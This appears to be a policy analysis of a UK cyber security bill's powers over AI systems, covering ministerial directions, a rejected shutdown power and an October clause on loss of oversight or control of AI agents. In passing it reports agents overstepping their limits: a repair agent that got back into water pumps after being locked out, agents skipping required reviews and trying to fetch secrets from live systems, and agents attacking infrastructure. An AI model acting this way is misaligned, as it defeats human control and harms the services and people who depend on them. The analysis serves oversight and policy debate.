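| Last-resort power | Possibly hours, once ministers had made regulations and companies had installed equipment | Data centre operators and providers of widely used AI systems | Unclear | Catastrophic risk; a report to Parliament within seven days; High Court review of enforcement |

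### An off switch for users

Together, the two kinds of direction would give ministers a fairly good way to disconnect essential services from an AI model, including one that runs abroad. Each direction would go to a particular organisation, so ministers could disconnect an electricity company while a hospital kept using the same model. If five electricity companies used it, ministers would need to send five directions. This would be slower than sending one order to the developer, but it would not depend on the developer's cooperation.

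Ministers would also need to know who was using the model. The electricity company might buy its control software from a British firm without knowing which AI model the software contained. A vendor-related direction has to name the supplier and the product, so officials might first have to find out which model the software used, or else ban the whole software package.

Disconnecting the model could also leave the company unable to run its network properly. NCC Group advises organisations to ask how quickly they could respond if they had to restrict or remove a supplier. Neither kind of direction requires them to rehearse this. A minister could order them to prepare, but only after identifying a risk to national security.

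The September statement's argument about misuse "elsewhere" also applies to these directions, yet the government had proposed the vendor-related ones only weeks earlier. The government could reasonably reply that a ban for one company is narrower and less disruptive than blocking a model for the whole country.

The directions do not cover most users, since ministers could not send one to every shop, law firm and household that uses a chatbot. If an agent was attacking from outside, ministers could order the victim to strengthen its defences or disconnect its systems, but little more.

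There is also a gap when a developer tests an unreleased model, because the company may not supply anything that essential services depend on. If its agents escaped from a British data centre and attacked a hospital, the minister could give a direction to the hospital but perhaps not to the developer. The data centre's operator would be covered, but could argue that nothing was wrong with its own systems. Clement-Jones's clause would have let the minister close the data centre if the attack posed a catastrophic risk. Without the clause, the minister might have to use the Civil Contingencies Act for the first time.

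## The AI powers the government added in October

Five weeks after rejecting the shutdown power, the government proposed a power that would let officials find out what had happened when people lost control of an AI agent. It could apply to developers in other countries.

### From the announcement to the Commons

Kanishka Narayan's announcement of 12 October was mostly a list of things the government would look into. It would explore strengthening parts of the Bill, and other legislation, to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). AISI and the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) were considering how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents. The government would also look at how organisations could identify and report near misses, in which an AI system almost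 causes harm. The next day, *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* (Collins, 2026) reported that Narayan wanted more done about unauthorised activity by AI agents.

The government tabled its amendment a week later, on Monday 19 October. According to Telecompaper, the amendment was meant to help the government learn how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent repeats. By then the Bill had reached report stage in the Lords, usually the last stage at which peers make substantial changes. Peers debated the new clause the following Monday, 26 October, and added it to the Bill. The government published a factsheet on 3 November.

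The Bill then returned to the Commons, which had last debated it in June. At this stage MPs consider only the changes made by the Lords, and they did so on a Tuesday in late November. On 30 November the government still planned to pass the Bill, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026), so the new clause was not yet law.

### How the clause would work

Miller, the chief technology officer of the AI security company HelmGuard, says the government could use the power when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident.

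In ordinary English, oversight of an agent means knowing what it is doing, and control means being able to direct or stop it. People can lose one and keep the other. Engineers clearly lost control, in this sense, of the repair agent in Slough, which got back into the water companies' pumps after they had locked it out. If the agent had changed the settings overnight and nobody had noticed until the morning, that would have been a loss of oversight, even if a single command could have stopped it.

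Those words are harder to apply to an attack by criminals. On 27 November the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions, announced disruption to some of its online services, and later confirmed that a cyber attack had caused it. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that Burnham told MPs the speed and nature of the activity indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. If those tools did what the attackers wanted, nobody had lost control of them. If criminals had instead tricked an organisation's own agent into working for them, the organisation would have lost control of it.

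Attacks like the one on the DWP are becoming common. Burnham said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined. According to IBTimes UK, the NCSC found that AI had made the attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper, but that the attackers were not exploiting new weaknesses. The Bill's ordinary security duties address that problem better than the October clause, which seems to be meant for agents that go wrong without anyone intending it.

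Officials would want a company's records to find out whether it had lost control of an agent, but they might need to know that before they could ask for the records. The power would not be much use in the first few days unless officials could use it on reasonable suspicion. It would also help less when nobody knew whose agent it was, as in the week after the Hugging Face attack.

#### Who would have to cooperate

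Officials could inspect AI companies, test their systems and make developers run their own tests, according to Smith, who calls the government's discretion "very broad".

In her account, the Bill could reach a foreign developer through its rules for critical suppliers, the companies whose failure could disrupt essential services. If an energy company or data centre uses an AI model, she writes, both the model and its developer could come within the Bill. The developer would not need a British office. *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith from before the October amendment, explains that the Bill covers organisations that provide relevant services in the UK, wherever they are established.

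If the American AI model used by the electricity company in north-west England started cutting off whole districts, the company's own records would show which instructions had arrived from Virginia and when, but not why the model had produced them. The developer could check its own records of the same requests and run those requests through the model again to see whether it made the same mistake. If the developer counted as a critical supplier, officials could require it to do this and tell them the result. Without that power, they could only ask, and the developer might want to consult its lawyers before responding.

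The powers would be harder to apply to a developer if no essential service used its model, for example because the model was unreleased. The developer might still be covered because of another model it sold.

Smith thinks the developer of an open-weight model could also be covered if a product built on it ended up in an energy company. That is less certain, because the energy company would have its own copy of the weights, and the developer could go bankrupt without interrupting the service. A regulator might still try to designate the developer, since a fault in the model would matter. But the developer would have no records of what the energy company's copy had done, so officials would learn more from the energy company.

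#### What ministers would decide later

Much of the detail would come in secondary legislation, the rules that ministers make under powers in an Act. Telecompaper reports that the government will also consult industry. In February the minister had already told the Commons committee that the Bill did not set out critical suppliers' security duties and that secondary legislation would define them after a consultation, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 12*. An American developer could therefore learn from the Bill that it might become a critical supplier, but not everything it would then have to do.

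The government also proposed that information under the Bill could be shared only with countries in the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), Switzerland and Britain's partners in the Five Eyes alliance. In June it had voted down an amendment against sharing information with countries that cannot guarantee a fair trial, and the new limit was a partial concession to a related concern. If the limit covers what officials learn about AI agents, they could warn the United States and France about a dangerous agent, but perhaps not Japan or South Korea.

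#### Sanctions, but no order to stop

As Smith describes the sanctions, ministers could impose them on a company that refused to cooperate, however safe its model was. A developer that answered every question and carried out every test would have met its obligations, even if the tests went badly.

None of the powers that Smith and Miller describe would let a minister order anyone to stop an AI system or restrict its use. If a test showed that the model in Virginia was unsafe, the minister would need a different power, such as a national security direction requiring the electricity company to disconnect it. The minister could use the October clause to get the evidence for that direction. This might be valuable, because in the incidents of 2026 people spent far longer finding out what was happening than turning anything off.

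### Whether October contradicts September

In September the government said that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing it elsewhere. In October it sought authority over developers abroad. The two positions can both be right, because the October clause does not block anything. What officials learn from a developer in Virginia could help a British electricity company avoid a second failure, whatever people in other countries do with the same model. The clause also fits the "further targeted interventions" that officials said in September they were exploring.

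The clause weakens the September argument for refusing a shutdown power. If British law can make a Californian company test its model, and punish it for refusing, then it could also make the company withdraw the model from British customers or stop an agent that was attacking a British hospital. Such orders would be harder to enforce, because a test takes some staff time, whereas a withdrawal would lose the company sales and give it more reason to resist, but this is a difference of degree. A government that believes it can regulate developers abroad needs another reason for lacking the power to give them emergency orders, and the disruption a shutdown would cause could be one.

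Like much of the Bill, the clause would fail the September test. A criminal gang using an open-weight model will not comply with a Cabinet Office request for information, and the government may be unable to enforce the clause against a developer with no British customers. Ministers were willing to act anyway, which was sensible because few laws would pass such a test.

Baroness Lloyd's reply in Grand Committee is harder to reconcile with the clause. She had argued that the Bill was technology-neutral and that regulating developers would not stop hostile users. Within seven weeks the government proposed the clause, which deals specifically with AI agents, places requirements on developers, and is not mainly about hostile users.

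Miller writes that people widely see the Hugging Face attack as the reason the Lords added AI agents to the Bill. But the attack happened in July, well before Baroness Lloyd spoke, so it cannot by itself explain why the government changed its mind afterwards. Anthropic disclosed another incident on 9 September, and researchers linked OpenAI's agents to the RubyGems attack two days later. Coxon's resignation had also put AI safety on the front pages. Any of these might have contributed to the change. According to LBC, Burnham later told MPs that Narayan had done an "outstanding job" of improving everyone's understanding of AI over a few months, and admitted that he had needed persuading to appoint an AI minister to the Cabinet.

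On 30 November Burnham called for an international agreement on AI with four guardrails. Two of them, openness from developers about risks and incidents and checks by independent experts, resemble what the October clause would do in the UK. Another was that people can tell when AI is going wrong "and step in", as IT Pro quotes him. The clause would help officials tell when an agent had gone wrong, but they would still need other powers to step in.

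### Thin scrutiny and slower access

Smith had two main objections. The first was that the government had introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, and she predicted that the debate on 26 October would be Parliament's only real chance to examine it. She was too pessimistic, because MPs debated the Bill again in November.

Her complaint is still a good one. The Commons committee studied the Bill line by line in February, with written evidence from dozens of organisations. UK Parliament lists Microsoft, Cloudflare, National Grid and the campaign group PauseAI UK among them. The clause was only added in October, so none of them could comment on it. Two Lords committees, on the constitution and on the powers that Bills give to ministers, had already published their reports in July. Parliament can normally only accept or reject secondary legislation, not amend it, so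 MPs and peers will have less influence over the missing details than they would have had over the Bill.

Peers had not debated this clause, though they had debated other proposals on the same subject. Lord Tarassenko wanted statutory powers for AISI, and Baroness Kidron wanted the Bill to cover AI products. The government could reply that peers had therefore been asking for something like this for months.

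Smith also objected that regulation could delay British access to the best models. She argued that Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese models, including for cyber security. She cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States.

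These percentages measure how often releases were delayed but not for how long, so a model released in Britain a week late counts the same as one never released there, though the second matters far more to a British hospital. They also don't show the cause. Smith blames "regulatory friction", but a developer might launch at home first because it is short of computing power or wants to test a product in a smaller market. Before blaming the law, a reader would need to know which models the researchers counted and how they decided why each one was late.

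The British figure in particular is weak evidence against the October clause, because the delays it describes happened without the clause. Britain had no general law on frontier AI at the time, so any regulation that caused the delays covered something else, such as personal data.

The comparison with the EU is more useful to Smith, because the EU does have an AI law. The gap between the two figures is four percentage points, so if the AI Act caused all of it, copying the Act might delay one more release in 25 in Britain. But the EU's other digital laws could account for some of the gap, and the October clause is much narrower than the AI Act. A power to investigate after an incident gives a developer less reason to postpone a launch than a duty to satisfy a regulator beforehand. The power might still make a cautious company hesitate, especially while the secondary legislation was unwritten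 and nobody knew how often ministers would demand tests.

Smith's example of what Britain could lose is the discovery in October of a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70% of websites use. The researchers who found it used OpenAI's tools. HSF Kramer mentions two critical flaws, which had gone unnoticed for more than a decade, and says the NCSC urged British organisations to install the corrected version. The correction was public, so British websites benefited whether or not they had access to the model. Late access would do more harm to an organisation that needed to search its own private software, such as a bank that got a model a month after foreign criminals did.

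### Near misses and other gaps

Critics on the other side thought the government would learn too little under the clause. Miller writes that when HelmGuard began to monitor its own AI agents, it found them changing colleagues' code, skipping required reviews and bringing in unapproved outside software. One agent tried to fetch secrets (in software, usually passwords and digital keys) from the company's live systems, but HelmGuard's defences stopped it. The agents had no malicious purpose. They did these things 50 to 100 steps into a task, and a person checking only the final result would have seen nothing wrong.

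The attempt to fetch secrets caused no incident, so under the Bill a company would report it voluntarily, if at all. Miller thinks this is a mistake because near misses give early warning. He has a commercial interest, since AI security companies benefit when other businesses worry about their agents. But the events of 2026 support him. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face attack and decided they did not need to stop the test. Under a law that required reports only after an incident, the company would not have had to report those signs.

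The government had an earlier chance to collect some of this information. On 5 February Ben Spencer, the Conservative spokesman, proposed adding a question to the incident reports that the Bill requires. It would have asked organisations whether the incident involved a type of failure, new to their sector, in an autonomous or adaptive system based on machine learning. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026) shows that the question covered failures whose effects had been "mitigated or prevented". Spencer withdrew the amendment after the minister said that the Bill was technology-agnostic. Organisations would have answered the question only when they had an incident to report, so it would not have captured every failure. In October the government promised to look at near misses again, but in late November reporting them was still voluntary.

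Compulsory reporting could send a regulator so many reports that it would struggle to spot the important ones. If a small company like HelmGuard found so many odd actions by its agents, a bank with thousands of agents might find hundreds a day. Ministers could reasonably use secondary legislation to limit the duty to serious cases, such as an agent trying to obtain passwords or reach systems outside its task.

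Miller also objects to the words "loss of oversight", because "you can't lose oversight you never had". A company that has never monitored its agents might argue that it had lost nothing, and so escape questions that a more careful company would have to answer. A court would probably not accept this argument, and the company would also have trouble showing that it controlled an agent it had not been watching. Still, changing "loss" to "lack" would easily remove the doubt.

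In the November debate, Dame Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would catch, and he said he might have to write to her. The Hugging Face attack was the obvious example, but perhaps he avoided it because the victim was an American company and the clause might not have applied. His answer was awkward because the government had tabled the clause a month earlier and published a factsheet about it. Parliament puts letters that ministers promise MPs in the Commons Library and on its website, so any written answer would be public.

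Stuart Harvey, the chief executive of Datactic, wanted the government to act before anything went wrong. He told IT Pro that Britain should push to see what data goes into frontier models and how developers govern it, and should consider making transparency "a condition of operating here". Like the October clause, his proposal would rely on foreign companies wanting to keep their British customers. It would be more likely than the clause to cause the delays Smith fears, because developers would have to satisfy the government before selling a model, not just after an incident.

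Lord Birt complained that the Bill as a whole covered only 12 sectors of national infrastructure and left out too much of the economy, Mondaq reports. Recent attacks partly support his view. Cyber attackers stopped Marks & Spencer from taking online orders for weeks and closed Jaguar Land Rover's factories for more than a month, but neither clothes retailing nor car making is an essential service under the Bill. If an AI agent accidentally caused similar damage, the October clause might not apply unless the agent also disrupted an organisation that the Bill covers.

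Birt proposed a single regulator, the Office for Cyber Resilience, which could recommend adding new sectors as threats emerged. The government rejected the idea and kept the existing twelve regulators. This could be inconvenient for AI in particular, because the same model may route electricity, answer patients' questions and help run a data centre. Three regulators might each see one small fault without realising that the faults had the same cause. If ministers or AISI collected the information centrally, they could notice the pattern, and the developer would have to explain the problem only once.
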